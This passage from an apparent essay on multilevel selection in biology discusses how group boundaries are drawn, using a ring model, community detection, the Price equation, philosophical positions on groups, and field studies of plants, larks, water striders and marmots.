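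Counting surviving offspring also enlarges the neighbourhoods. Individual 1's offspring compete with those of individuals up to two places away, and the number of competing offspring depends on helpers up to three places from individual 1. Its number of surviving offspring therefore depends on everyone in the ring except individual 5, directly opposite. A regression on the two adjacent neighbours, which described births perfectly, would omit most of the individuals who affect survival. Lion and colleagues show that an empty place beside an individual removes a possible source of help but also provides room for its offspring, so the effect of empty places on selection can be positive or negative.

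### Models with multiple membership

The multiple-membership model is a standard statistical model for data in which individuals belong to several groups. Education researchers use it to estimate how much schools differ in their effects on pupils when some pupils change schools. A pupil who spent two years at one school and one at another has a membership of two-thirds in the first and one-third in the second. The time spent at each school is a sensible basis for these shares, and the schools are known in advance.

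A biologist could adapt the model to selection by adding a group variable to the regression. Each individual's value would be the average of its groups' mean traits, weighted by its shares. With the triples and shares of one-third, individual 1 has a value of (0.67 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.89. If X stands for this variable, the best-fitting equation for the ring is

w = 1.5 − 2.5z + 4.5X

Like the neighbour regression, the equation gives every individual's fitness exactly. But its contributions are −0.625 and +0.625, two and a half times as large as −0.25 and +0.25. They differ because X, like an ordinary group mean, includes the individual's own trait, here with a weight of one-third. X also includes the traits of the two individuals two places away, who have no effect on the individual's fitness. The fit remains exact only because exactly one of those two is always a helper in this ring. In a larger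 population, the number of helpers among them would vary and the fit would be worse, which might alert the biologist to the mistake.

Multiple-membership models are therefore most useful when the groups exist independently of the analysis and individuals divide their time among them, as an animal might between two roosts. In a population like the ring, the biologist would have to invent both the groups and each individual's share in them, which the neighbour regression does not require.

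### Letting an algorithm draw the groups

Network researchers have developed methods, known as community detection, that search for groups in a record of who interacts with whom. One widely used method looks for the partition with the highest modularity. For each group, take the share of all links that fall inside it, and subtract the share that would be expected if links were random but everyone kept the same number of them. In the new ring, a group of n has an expected share of (n/8)². The score of a partition is the sum over its groups:

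score = sum of [share of links inside the group − γ × (n/8)²]

The number γ is the resolution, and the user chooses it. A higher value penalises large groups more heavily and so leads to smaller ones. The usual value is 1. In the new ring, the best partition changes with γ as follows:

| Resolution γ | Best partition | Ways to place it on the ring | Between part of the Price split |
|---|---|---|---|
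| below 0.5 | the whole ring | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | two blocks of four | 4 | 0 or +0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.33 | two triples and a pair | 8 | between +0.042 and +0.083 |
| 1.33 to 4 | four pairs | 2 | 0 or +0.125 |
| above 4 | eight singletons | 1 | 0 |

At the usual setting, the algorithm would divide the ring into two groups of three and one of two, which a person looking at the ring would be unlikely to suggest. These groups can be placed around the ring in eight equally good ways, and many programs would output only one of them. If a biologist then used the Price equation to split selection into within-group and between-group parts, the between-group part would depend partly on which placement the program had arbitrarily produced.

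In the original ring, by contrast, every link joins the members of a true pair, and the true pairs score higher than any other partition for every γ between 0 and 8. A biologist who has recorded the interactions can therefore vary the resolution before calculating selection. If one partition stays clearly ahead over a wide range, as in the original ring, imposing it on slightly overlapping groups loses little. If the best partition keeps changing, or several tie, the neighbour regression is safer because it uses the same record of interactions without requiring the biologist to choose a partition.

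## Whether some boundaries are more real than others

A biologist who varies the resolution and keeps the partition that ranks highest throughout is treating some partitions as better than others. Conventionalists, nominalists and realists disagree about whether the biologist has discovered something about the population or found a useful summary of it.

### Translating between individuals and groups

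Conventionalists hold that a biologist can describe the same selection with fitnesses for individuals or with fitnesses for groups, and that no fact about the population makes one description the correct one. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith give the translation. In their model, groups contain n individuals of type A or B, and an individual's fitness depends only on its own type and on i, the number of A's in its group. The individual description uses two lists of numbers:

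α_i = offspring of each A in a group with i A's

β_i = offspring of each B in a group with i A's

The group description uses two others:

π_i = total offspring of a group with i A's

φ_i = the fraction of those offspring that come from its A's

Adding up a group's offspring leads from the first description to the second:

π_i = i × α_i + (n − i) × β_i

φ_i = i × α_i / π_i

Dividing the A's part of the total by the number of A's gives back α_i, and dividing the rest by the number of B's gives back β_i.

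In the original ring of eight, with the true pairs as groups and helpers as type A, the numbers are:

| Helpers in the pair | Offspring of a helper (α) | Offspring of a non-helper (β) | Offspring of the pair (π) | Helpers' fraction (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | none present | 6 | 1 |

Each description has four numbers that can vary, because the fractions for unmixed pairs have to be 0 and 1. Predicting the next generation also requires the frequencies of the three kinds of pair, which are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both descriptions then predict 40% helpers, since the individual description gives an average of 1 offspring from helpers out of 2.5 per individual, and the group description gives 2 out of 5 per pair.

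Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the individual and group numbers, because each makes different facts easy to see. The individual numbers show how helping would affect a newcomer's own offspring. A newcomer paired with a non-helper would leave 1 offspring if it helped and 2 if it didn't. If it were paired with a helper, it would leave 3 if it helped and 4 if it didn't. Helping therefore declines whenever pairs form at random, which is hard to see from π and φ. The group numbers make it easy to see that pairs with more helpers are more productive. The choice is also partly a matter of habit, since game theorists usually assign fitness to individuals, while population geneticists usually assign it to genotypes, which are groups of two gene copies.

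Sober and Wilson accept that the individual description predicts the right outcome, but argue that it doesn't explain the evolution of altruism, since only the multilevel description represents the causes. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith leave aside whether group selection is a causal force, so their algebra doesn't resolve this objection.

The algebra doesn't show that group boundaries are conventional either, because both descriptions count the A's in an individual's group and so need the groups to be defined in advance. The translation also works for the shifted pairs, where helpers average 2 offspring, non-helpers average 3 and no pair is mixed. It again predicts 40% helpers. But the four helpers in these pairs leave 3, 3, 1 and 1 offspring, although each is supposedly paired with another helper. Fitness therefore depends on something besides an individual's type and its group's composition, which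 the model doesn't allow. An experimenter who relied on the averages would expect helpers newly paired with other helpers to leave 2 offspring each, but they would leave 3. One can accept that the choice between individual and group descriptions is conventional and still think that the shifted pairs are the wrong groups.

Sometimes two groupings both meet the model's requirement. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith give a simplified life cycle of a parasitic fluke. Three young parasites, brought together at random, enter a snail. Each doubles, and one ant swallows all six. If any of the six are altruists, one altruist forms a cyst in the ant's brain and dies. The ant then climbs a blade of grass, where a sheep or cow is likely to eat it along with the surviving parasites.

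If the parasites are grouped by ant, altruists are clumped, because doubling means that they never occur singly. This clumping lets them spread when rare, although they would lose if groups of six formed at random. The parasites are not clumped if they are grouped by snail. A lone altruist then does well because it produces two copies, one of which dies for the other's benefit. It therefore leaves 1 successful offspring, against 0.2 for a parasite in a snail without altruists. Both groupings predict that the two types will coexist, but clumping explains this only when the parasites are grouped by ant. There is no biological reason to prefer the ant to the snail.

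### Groupings chosen for a purpose

Nominalists extend this tolerance to all groupings. On their view, "group selection favours helping" is an incomplete statement until the speaker specifies the groups. By the Price split, group selection favours helping relative to the true pairs but not relative to the shifted pairs. These two results don't conflict, because they are about different groupings. *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups* argues that common definitions of real groups are untestable. Nominalism has an obvious appeal for anyone who accepts that argument, since a verdict about a stated grouping doesn't require the groups to be real.

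The choice of boundaries can also have practical consequences. Suppose a keeper has room for the offspring of only one half of the ring. Helpers produce 7 of the 11 offspring in the first block (1–4) and 1 of the 9 in the second (5–8), so the share of helpers will be 64% or 11%, depending on which block the keeper chooses. For this purpose the blocks are the right groups, even though each contains two pairs that never interact.

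One objection to nominalism is that it seems to make mistakes about groups impossible, since even the observer who circled the shifted pairs has said something true about them. A nominalist can reply that a stated purpose sets a standard. If the purpose is to predict what happens when individuals change companions, the true pairs serve it and the shifted pairs do not, whatever anyone stipulates. A realist will answer that this is what makes the true pairs real. They then agree about the ring, but the realist holds, and the nominalist denies, that finding out who affects whom has priority over other purposes when a biologist speaks of group selection without qualification.

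### Measuring individuals alone and together

The best evidence for realism is the multicellular organism. A human body is a group of cells, and its distant ancestors were single cells. Few biologists would say that the cells of one body belong together only by convention, or that the origin of multicellular life was just a new way to sort cells. A conventionalist could say so, but would have trouble explaining why biologists treat the origin of multicellular life as an event with a date and causes.

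A realist also needs a way to recognise groups that are less obvious than bodies. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, starts by comparing individuals in a group with the same individuals alone. He imagines removing each cell from a simple multicellular organism, measuring its resistance to ultraviolet radiation, and averaging the results. If the average equals the value measured in the intact organism, resistance is what the philosopher William Wimsatt calls an aggregative property, meaning that putting the cells together has added nothing. If the two values differ, the cells interact.

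Interaction alone doesn't establish a boundary. Bacteria in a biofilm, a layer of cells stuck to a surface, resist antibiotics better together than alone, but the layer may have no internal divisions. One proposed test therefore adds a second step, which compares groups of the same composition, meaning that their members have the same traits when alone. Such groups should show the same average trait in place, whatever individuals surround them. For example, suppose the members of two groups average 2 when alone. The boundaries pass if both groups average 4 in place. They fail if one averages 4 and the other 5, because the members of the two groups must then be interacting differently.

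### False groups that pass

An invented population, which is not one of his examples, exposes a gap in this test. Individuals live in pairs and interact only with their partners. When alone, type a has trait 1 and type b has trait 0. A partner of type a raises an individual's trait by 1, and a partner of type b leaves it unchanged. An observer mistakes two pairs for one group of four:

| Supposed group | Traits alone | Traits in place | Mean alone | Mean in place |
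|---|---|---|---|---|
| {aa, bb} | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {ab, ab} | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mean rises by 0.5 in each union, which shows interaction. The two unions also pass the second step, because they have the same composition and the same mean in place. Every a raises exactly one partner by 1, so the total rise in any set of complete pairs equals its number of a's, however the individuals are paired. A larger sample would therefore contain no exceptions. Changing the surrounding individuals wouldn't expose the error either, since no effect crosses the edge of a union.

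A stricter version of the test applies to individuals. If two individuals have the same trait when alone, and their groups have the same mean trait when their members are together, both individuals must gain the same amount from being in their groups. The unions fail this version because an individual of type a gains 1 in the first union and 0 in the second.

As stated, though, the stricter condition can also reject the true pairs. Suppose a has trait 0 when alone, b has trait 1, and partners have the same effects as before. Then both members of an aa pair have trait 1, as do both members of a bb pair, while in an ab pair a has 0 and b has 2. Every pair has a mean of 1, yet an a gains 1 in an aa pair and 0 in an ab pair. If individuals are compared only between groups of the same composition, the condition accepts the true pairs and still rejects the unions.

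Groups with internal structure are harder to accommodate. In a solid ball of identical cells, the outer cells may shield the inner ones from radiation. An inner cell then gains more resistance from being in the group than a surface cell does, so the ball fails the condition even if its boundary is sharp. Many multicellular organisms would fail for the same reason, although they are the realist's best examples.

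An observer could divide a union, but not the ball, in two without separating members that interact. Uyenoyama and Feldman's requirement that a group be the smallest isolated collection would therefore exclude the unions and keep the ball. But to apply it, a biologist has to know who affects whom inside the proposed group, which can't be determined from group averages.

### A split that needs no partition

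Bourrat also uses the comparison between individuals alone and in company to divide selection. Write u for an individual's trait when alone and c for the change that its company makes, so that z = u + c. (His own symbols are different.) The covariance then splits into

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w, u) + Cov(w, c)

He reads the first part as selection on individuals and the second as selection on groups. Neither u nor c depends on where an observer draws the circles. To see the effect, take a population of four pairs, aa, bb, ab and ab, with a back at 1 and b at 0, and let each individual leave 1 offspring plus its trait in place:

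| Supposed groups | Price split, between part | Price split, within part | Isolated-trait part | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four pairs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {aa, bb} and {ab, ab} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Merging the pairs moves everything from the between part of the Price split to the within part but leaves the new split unchanged, which is a large advantage when boundaries are in doubt. But because the new split doesn't use groups, it can't show that any exist. Its context part could just as well be positive in a neighbour-structured population, where each individual has a different set of neighbours. A biologist therefore still needs to test for boundaries before calling the context part group selection.

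Bourrat has another reason for preferring this split. Biologists often describe individual and group selection as opposed, and he argues that this makes sense only if the strength of one can change without changing the other. In his example, one pair of individuals has trait values 1 and 2, another pair has 2 and 3, and each individual leaves as many offspring as its trait value. He then lowers the trait value of one individual in the second pair from 2 to 1 without changing its number of offspring. In the Price split, the slope of relative fitness on the group mean doubles from 0.5 to 1, although he has altered only one individual. In his own split, the slope on u falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the slope on c stays at 1.

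The result relies on his assumption that u and c are independent, so that changing an individual's isolated trait does not change the effect of company. In his example they are slightly correlated, because the pair with the higher isolated traits also gains more from company. Before the change, the context part of Cov(w, z) is 0.125, and half of it comes from this correlation. In a population of only aa and bb pairs, u and c would be the same number for everyone, and no record of offspring could separate their effects.

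Bourrat replies that independence only has to be possible in principle. Changing one member's trait while holding the others constant necessarily changes the group mean, but one can coherently suppose that u changes while c does not. That seems correct, and it shows that u and c are different quantities, though not that they act separately in a given population. Bourrat's biological example is the woodlouse, which uses less oxygen and dries out less easily in a cluster. He expects that one could change a woodlouse's own resistance to drying without affecting what it gains from clustering, but says that only an experiment could confirm this.

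The split also assumes that offspring inherit exactly the trait value their parent had when measured with its partners. An individual of type a with trait 2 would have to leave offspring with trait 2, even if those offspring had partners of type b. This assumption is reasonable for cells whose descendants live in similar bodies, but much less so for animals that take new companions each generation.

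Traits that are the same alone and in a group raise a different difficulty. In the ring of eight, individuals help or don't help regardless of whether they have a partner, so c is zero for everyone. The split therefore assigns the whole −0.25 to individuals, and the first step of the test finds no interaction in the true pairs, although partners affect each other's number of offspring. For such cases, Bourrat has a second version that splits fitness instead of the trait. If helping still reduces a solitary helper's number of offspring, an individual's fitness when alone is 2 − z, and having a partner adds twice the partner's trait. The two parts are then −0.25 and 0, the same as in the neighbour approach. Bourrat prefers the trait version because, in the fitness version, one individual's extra offspring change everyone else's relative fitness, which violates his independence requirement.

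If the boundary test uses offspring number as the trait, false groups can pass it again, this time the shifted pairs. Both pairs of helpers average 1 offspring per member alone and 2 in place, and both pairs of non-helpers average 2 alone and 3 in place. The shifted pairs pass because groups of the same composition match. Changing their surroundings would show that they are false groups, since the average for (2,3) would fall to 1 if individual 1 stopped helping. Comparing groups as they occur is therefore a weaker test than changing a group's neighbours and measuring it again.

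### Organisms that cannot live alone

All of this assumes that biologists can measure individuals in isolation. The ideal experiment would remove an individual's interactions with others and change nothing else. A woodlouse survives isolation reasonably well, but a cell from a mammal's liver survives only in a culture dish that supplies much of what the body did. Isolation also may not reverse a trait that formed during development.

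The usual remedy is to measure a substitute, such as a solitary relative or ancestor with the same version of the relevant gene, or the closest available version. Experimenters have compared how fast lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that evolved under selection on whole groups grow with how fast their presumably more independent ancestors grow. The volvocine algae allow a similar comparison between species because they range from single cells to bodies of thousands of cells.

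However, a single-celled relative is an imperfect substitute for a cell of a large alga, because the alga's cells have evolved since their ancestors lived alone. Some of the difference between the two therefore lies in the cells themselves, and the context part would include it even if it had nothing to do with present interactions. This error is likely to be greatest where cells have depended on one another longest, so the method is least reliable for organisms that everyone accepts as groups and most reliable for loose clusters, whose status as groups is doubtful.

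### What equivalence leaves open

Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of models of group selection and related theories, 68 of which discussed whether different models are equivalent. Only 12 of the 68 affirmed equivalence without limiting what it explains, and only 3 rejected it. Another 14 accepted the mathematical equivalence but held that the explanations differ, and 39 took a mixed position or said it depends on the case. One author classified all the studies, and the counts cover only part of the literature because the search was limited to papers up to July 2025 with "model" or a related word in the title or keywords. The counts still suggest that few authors hold the simple positions that each side tends to attribute to the other.

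Martins and Nomura's distinction between formal, predictive and causal equivalence is more useful for the boundary question. Two models can agree in their algebra without making the same predictions, and can make the same predictions without identifying the same causes. The true pairs and the shifted pairs are formally equivalent, since both divide −0.25 without remainder, but they aren't predictively equivalent once an experimenter moves individuals or changes a neighbour's trait. The conventionalist argument therefore holds for individual and group descriptions of the true pairs, but not for a comparison of the true pairs with the shifted ones.

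Martins and Nomura also argue that biologists have to justify what a model treats as fixed. Population structure is often treated this way, but in some models it evolves together with cooperation. For example, if individuals inherit a tendency to form smaller groups, selection on helping may also change who lives with whom. The model then has to explain the boundaries too, and a partition that is accurate in one generation may be wrong a few generations later.

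## How field studies have chosen their groups

Field biologists have to divide a population into groups, whatever they think a group is, because contextual analysis requires a value for each individual's group. Since the mid-1990s they have applied the method to wild plants, birds and mammals, drawing group boundaries based on physical distances, gaps in the habitat and records of which animals associate with each other.

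### Circles in a patch of jewelweed

Jewelweed (*Impatiens capensis*), a North American annual that grows in damp, shady places, sets seed both from open flowers, which other plants can pollinate, and from flowers that fertilise themselves. Stevens, Goodnight and Kalisz (1995), in *Multilevel selection in natural populations of Impatiens capensis*, followed survival for two years and seed production for one. They presented their study as the first to divide selection on measured traits in a natural population into group and individual parts. They found group and individual selection acting in opposite directions for survival and self-fertilised seed, but only individual selection for seed from open flowers. Donohue (2004), in *Density-dependent multilevel selection in the Great Lakes sea rocket*, describes the opposing forces on plant size as similar in strength.

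The groups were circles with a radius of 25 centimetres inside one large patch. Nothing on the ground marks the edge of such a circle, so plants near the edge have close neighbours outside it. If every plant inside counts as a member and competes equally with everything up to 25 centimetres away, then for the average member, 41% of the area in which it competes lies outside the circle. If competition reaches only 10 centimetres, the figure is 17%.

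Kelly (1996), in *Kin selection in the annual plant Impatiens capensis*, tested whether jewelweeds affect their neighbours at about this distance. Kelly cut the growing tip off every jewelweed within 30 centimetres of some of the plants under observation, which tends to make the cut plants bushier, and left the neighbours of the others alone. The observed plants stood at least a metre apart, so no neighbour was within 30 centimetres of two of them. In the largest trial, with 80 observed plants, survival multiplied by fruit production was more than twice as high for those with cut neighbours (P < 0.02). In one patch the year before, plants with cut neighbours also produced more fruit (P < 0.007). In two other patches, the cutting barely changed the neighbours' shape, and the plants beside them did no better or worse than the rest.

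Neighbours affect a jewelweed, and the circles of Stevens and colleagues almost certainly included some of the plants responsible. But Kelly used only one radius when cutting neighbours, so the experiment cannot show how far the effect extends. Cutting only the plants between 30 and 60 centimetres away would have tested that. In the first year, for lack of staff, Kelly measured neighbours' traits only out to 20 centimetres, leaving more than half of the treated area unmeasured.

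### Choosing a circle by how well it fits

A biologist can justify using a circle half a metre across as the group by showing that larger circles explain no more of the variation in fitness. This is a better criterion than the size of the group coefficient. A circle larger than the real neighbourhood includes individuals that don't interact with the one at its centre. If their traits are unrelated to those of the real neighbours, including them should worsen the fit but not reduce the coefficient.

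The decline may be too small to detect when nearby plants have similar traits. Suppose that only plants within 25 centimetres matter and that their mean trait explains 10% of the variation in fitness. A circle of 35 centimetres contains about twice as many plants. If the traits of the extra plants are unrelated to those of the inner ones, the mean of the larger circle explains 5%. If the mean of the extra plants has a correlation of 0.8 with the mean of the inner ones, the larger circle's mean explains 9%. Neighbouring jewelweeds are often relatives and share the same soil and light, so a high correlation is plausible, and a biologist would need a very large sample to tell 9% from 10%. Similarity between neighbours can also make it hard to detect that a circle is too small, because its mean may closely track the traits of the plants it leaves out.

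A second problem arises if the biologist uses the same plants to choose the radius and then to test for group selection. The usual 5% threshold assumes a single test at a radius fixed beforehand. Suppose neighbours have no effect, and the biologist tries several radii and reports the P value of the one that fits best. With two nested circles, the larger holding twice as many plants, the chance of a false positive is about 8%. With five scales whose results were unrelated, it would be 23%. The figure for five nested circles would lie between those two, because the circles share many of their plants.

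Choosing the best-fitting scale also tends to exaggerate the reported coefficient. When there is no real effect, an estimate from one preset scale lies on average 0.8 standard errors from zero, while the best of five unrelated scales lies about 1.6 standard errors away. The standard error leaves out uncertainty about the radius, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary if the radius were known to be right. Two radii can fit almost equally well but give quite different coefficients, and the paper would then show a narrow range around one of them.

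Biologists could avoid most of this problem by choosing the radius from one sample of plants and testing for group selection on another. Jewelweed lives for one year, so two years of survival records would supply two separate samples. Splitting one year's plants at random would work less well, because plants from the two halves would grow side by side and share their surroundings. Biologists could also choose the radius without looking at fitness, for example by measuring how far a plant's leaves cast shade.

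### Boundaries taken from the habitat

In some populations, visible gaps separate the groups. In *Multilevel phenotypic selection on morphological characters in a metapopulation of Silene tatarica* (2003), Aspi, Jäkäläniemi and colleagues treated each spatially distinct stand of this northern Finnish riverbank plant as a group and measured reproductive success over two years. Selection favoured greater height at both the individual and stand levels. It favoured more stems on an individual plant but a lower average number of stems per plant in the stand.

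Studies that use gaps to separate stands must choose how wide a gap has to be. One possible rule would treat stands as distinct if they are more than 5 metres apart. *Local genetic population structure in an endangered plant species, Silene tatarica* reports estimated mean dispersal distances of 24.1 metres for pollen and 9.07 metres for seeds in an isolated island population. The mean for pollen is nearly five times the 5-metre threshold. The rule could still suit some purposes, since plants can exchange pollen across a gap without affecting each other's fitness much, but the choice of 5 metres would need a justification other than limited dispersal.

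Aspi and colleagues' explanations for their results make a single rule even harder to defend. They suggest that pollinators notice stands of tall plants more readily, and that stands with many stems attract reindeer. Pollinators and reindeer may well perceive different boundaries between stands. If so, the height and stem results require different partitions.

Dupont's lark, a small bird of the Spanish steppe, lives in patches of habitat that are 2 to 24 kilometres apart, and only 3% of marked males moved between patches. Few wild populations are separated this clearly. In *Multilevel Selection and Neighbourhood Effects from Individual to Metapopulation*, Laiolo and Obeso (2012) measured each male's repertoire by counting the distinct phrases in his song, and used life-span as the measure of fitness. The group variable was the mean repertoire of a male's neighbours in his local population,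 excluding his own. They knew the life-spans of 32 males from 15 populations.

With straight-line effects only, neither coefficient differed detectably from zero. It was 0.18 for the male's own repertoire (P = 0.58) and −0.14 for his neighbours' (P = 0.66). Adding squared terms changed the picture, as these coefficients and their standard errors show:

| Variable | Linear term | Squared term |
|---|---|---|
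| Male's own repertoire | −0.60 (0.153) | +1.24 (0.151) |
| Neighbours' mean repertoire | +0.45 (0.172) | −0.92 (0.171) |

Males with the simplest or most complex songs lived longest, and so did males whose neighbours had middling repertoires. Laiolo and Obeso acknowledge that the small sample may have inflated the estimates. They had also expected the advantage to increase linearly with repertoire size, and trying a curve after a straight line fails carries the same risk as trying a second radius.

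The group boundary may also affect their measure of fitness, which was each male's life-span divided by the mean for the other males in his group. If "group" here means the local population, good conditions that doubled the life-span of every male in a patch would leave these ratios unchanged. The regression could then detect only differences in how males fared relative to their own neighbours, which is less than most readers would take "selection between groups" to mean.

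### Boundaries made by the experimenter

In the laboratory, the walls of a tank can serve as the group boundary. In *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, Eldakar and Gallup (2011) scored male water striders for aggression and placed 30 of them in six isolated pools, each with five males and five females. Three pools received more aggressive males and three received less aggressive ones. Over three weeks, the less aggressive pools had a projected output of 102.1 new adults, compared with 32.3 for the more aggressive pools. A male's fitness was his share of the matings in his pool multiplied by the pool's output. The coefficient for fitness was +0.393 on a male's own aggression (P = 0.044) and −0.485 on his pool's average aggression (P = 0.015).

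Nobody can dispute who belonged to which pool. However, the pool average takes only six values, so a regression that treats 30 males as independent cases overstates the certainty of its coefficient. The direction of the effect is better supported, because a separate comparison that used pools as the cases also found that calmer pools were more productive.

The walls also prevented females from leaving aggressive males, as they can in a stream. When the same team had let the insects move between pools, a male's group was in effect the average of all the insects he had shared a pool with. Eldakar and Gallup explain that this made it hard to trace egg production and the survival of young to any one group, which is why they isolated the pools. Their coefficients therefore apply only when individuals can't move between groups.

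### Nineteen years of marmot groups

Yellow-bellied marmots are large ground squirrels that spend the summer in colonies. Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, used 19 years of observations from Colorado. They counted two marmots as associated if both used the same burrow, or if observers saw or trapped them in the same place within a day. A computer program then searched each year's associations for groups, using an imaginary walker that steps at random from one marmot to an associate. The program counted a set of marmots as a group if the walker tended to stay among them. The groups had between 2 and 35 members, with a mean of 7.65.

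The program grouped marmots only by shared space, so the researchers could not have tuned the boundaries, even by accident, to produce selection. It assigned each marmot to one group a year. Adult males often mate with females from several groups, so this left out some of their important contacts. The researchers therefore added each adult male to every group in which he had interacted with at least one member, but calculated his own scores and fitness only from his original group. The final groups overlap when used to describe a marmot's companions, though each marmot still belongs to only one group.

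Within the groups, Philson and colleagues mapped friendly contacts such as grooming and play, and measured four social traits at both the individual and group levels. For example, they paired an individual's number of partners with the group's density, the proportion of possible partnerships that exist. These measures depend on the boundary even more directly than a group mean does. If every marmot in two groups of five interacts with all its group-mates and no outsiders, each group has a density of 1. Merging the groups would leave every marmot with the same partners but lower the density to 0.44, because only 20 of the 45 possible partnerships would exist.

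The researchers rescaled each individual measure relative to the marmot's own group in that year, and each group measure relative to all groups in all years. They reasoned that selection depends on how individuals or groups compare with their rivals. On this view, a marmot's rivals are its group-mates, and a group's rivals are the other groups. However, measuring individuals as deviations from their group makes contextual analysis behave like the Price split, so a trait that affects only its bearer, like good eyesight, could look like a group effect. Such a trait should also show an effect at the individual level, so a group effect with no matching individual effect is harder to explain this way.

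The marmot results are mostly of this unmatched kind. Adult females reproduced better if they had fewer partners than their group-mates but shorter chains of contact to the rest of the group. The group effects were all on survival through hibernation. Adult females and yearling males survived better in groups that were harder to break apart. Adult females survived less well in groups where a marmot's partners also tended to be each other's partners, and adult males survived less well in closely connected groups. Neither a marmot's own position nor its group's structure had a detectable effect on summer survival, or on any outcome in yearling females.

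The individual gradient averaged 0.76 (standard error 0.26) across traits, ages and sexes, and the group gradient averaged 1.03 (0.43). Philson and colleagues conclude that selection on group structure is "just as strong, if not stronger". "Just as strong" is easier to accept than "stronger", because the difference between the averages is 0.27 and its standard error is about 0.50 if they are independent. Some gradients were also positive and others negative, so the averages are presumably of absolute values, and noisier estimates raise such an average even when there is no effect.

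Sample sizes ranged from 109 observations, for hibernation in adult males, to 363, for summer survival and for whether a female weaned a litter. Some group results lost statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The models accounted for repeated observations of the same marmot and for good and bad years, but not for everything else that members of a group shared, such as the quality of their burrows. Group-mates are therefore not fully independent, and the standard errors for the group effects are probably too small.

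### What happens beyond the chosen boundary

The lark, water strider and marmot studies each used only one way of dividing the animals into groups for any given measure of fitness, so we can't tell from them how much the group coefficients would change if the same animals were grouped differently. Laiolo and Obeso worked at two scales, but for the larger one, with 19 whole populations, they measured fitness by annual growth rate instead of life-span. Growth was higher where the population's own songs were complex (0.58, standard error 0.18) and where those of the nearest population were simple (−0.39, standard error 0.16). Because the fitness measures differ, these coefficients can't be compared with those for life-span to find the effect of changing the boundary.

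One of their tests does bear on the boundary, because it measured whether the songs of the nearest other population affected a male's life-span. The coefficient was −0.009 (P = 0.96). Taken at face value, this suggests that effects on life-span stop at the edge of the local population. But with only 32 males, the result is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to +0.4. They also tested only for a straight-line effect, and a straight-line test had missed the influence of the male's own population.

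Donohue built a check for false groups into an experiment with sea rocket, an annual plant of the Great Lakes beaches. Seedlings grew in plots at three densities. At the lowest density, four plants each grew alone in a square 25 centimetres wide, and at the higher densities 8 or 20 plants shared a square of that size. Donohue calculated group means for the lone plants as well, although they were not expected to interact. Any group selection among them would have been evidence of shared soil or some other artefact, but Donohue found none. Group selection did appear among the sets of eight, where short, heavy plants did best alongside tall, light ones. The check is good but incomplete evidence that this selection was not an artefact, because four lone plants are spread over a larger area than eight crowded ones and so share their soil less closely.

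Other researchers have studied scale directly. In *Scale dependence of sex ratio in wild plant populations*, Sanderson, Augat and colleagues mapped two populations of *Silene vulgaris*, in which some plants are female and the rest have both sexes. They found that the local sex ratio varied over short distances. The neighbourhood radius therefore affects how much variation selection can act on. If half the plants are female and the sexes are mixed at random, the proportion of females has a standard deviation of 0.22 among 5 neighbours but only 0.07 among 50. The group contribution depends on this variation, so it can shrink as the radius grows even if the coefficient stays the same. In *The scale dependency of trait‐based tree neighborhood models*, Zambrano (2020) asked whether the effect of crowding on the growth and survival of trees in Puerto Rico changes with the size of the neighbourhood.

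Donohue's densest plots show that even a planted clump can be the wrong unit of analysis. With 20 seedlings in one square, group selection seemed to disappear, although crowding should have strengthened interactions. Neighbours' traits affected plants at the centre of the clump differently from those at its edge, and the analysis of the whole clump had averaged these effects.

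## Groups that interact and groups that reproduce

The field studies measured how long individuals lived and how many offspring they left, but none counted how many new groups each group founded. Such a count would make no sense for jewelweed, since nobody could say which of next year's circles came from a given circle. Other groups do found new ones. In Britain, a few queens of the wood ant *Formica lugubris* may leave a nest with some of its workers and build another close by. When groups reproduce, a biologist needs to know which individuals affect one another's fitness and which individuals found a new group together, since these may be different sets.

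### Interaction and descent

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles in natural selection. Replicators, such as genes, pass on their structure in copies. Interactors, such as organisms, interact with their environment as wholes, and their success or failure causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes four meanings of "unit of selection", one of which is the interactor.

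An interactor need not have offspring of its own kind. Wilson's trait groups are arguably interactors, since some lose fewer members to predators than others. But they dissolve into the mating pool, so they produce new individuals but not daughter groups.

Okasha calls groups whose members interact "ecological" and groups whose members share descent "genealogical." Unrelated insects feeding on one leaf form an ecological group. Sibling seeds scattered by the wind form a genealogical group, even if they never affect one another.

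In 1988, a year after proposing contextual analysis, Damuth and Heisler named two ways of studying selection on groups. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, distinguishes them by how they measure a group's fitness. Multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) counts the offspring of the group's members, while multilevel selection 2 (MLS2) counts the group's daughter groups. Damuth and Heisler regarded both as aspects of any case of multilevel selection. They thought MLS1 usually suited studies of living populations better, and MLS2 suited selection among species, where the daughter groups are new species.

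### Two groups with opposite rankings

The two counts can rank the same groups in opposite orders. In this invented example, inheritance is perfect and nobody moves between groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 4 helpers | 4 non-helpers |
| Offspring | 12 | 8 |
| Daughter groups | 1 | 2 |
| Offspring per member | 3 | 2 |
| Members per daughter group | 12 | 4 |

Group A, which is made up of helpers, is fitter than group B when fitness is measured by offspring per member (3 against 2), but less fit when it is measured by daughter groups (1 against 2). Helpers therefore rise from 50% to 60% of individuals, while helper groups fall from a half to a third of all groups.

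The one-level Price equation gives both results, depending on whether the units are individuals or groups. With individuals as units, the covariance of trait and fitness is +0.25 and mean fitness is 2.5, so the share of helpers rises by 0.1. With groups as units, the covariance is −0.25 and mean fitness is 1.5 daughter groups, so the share of helper groups falls by 0.167.

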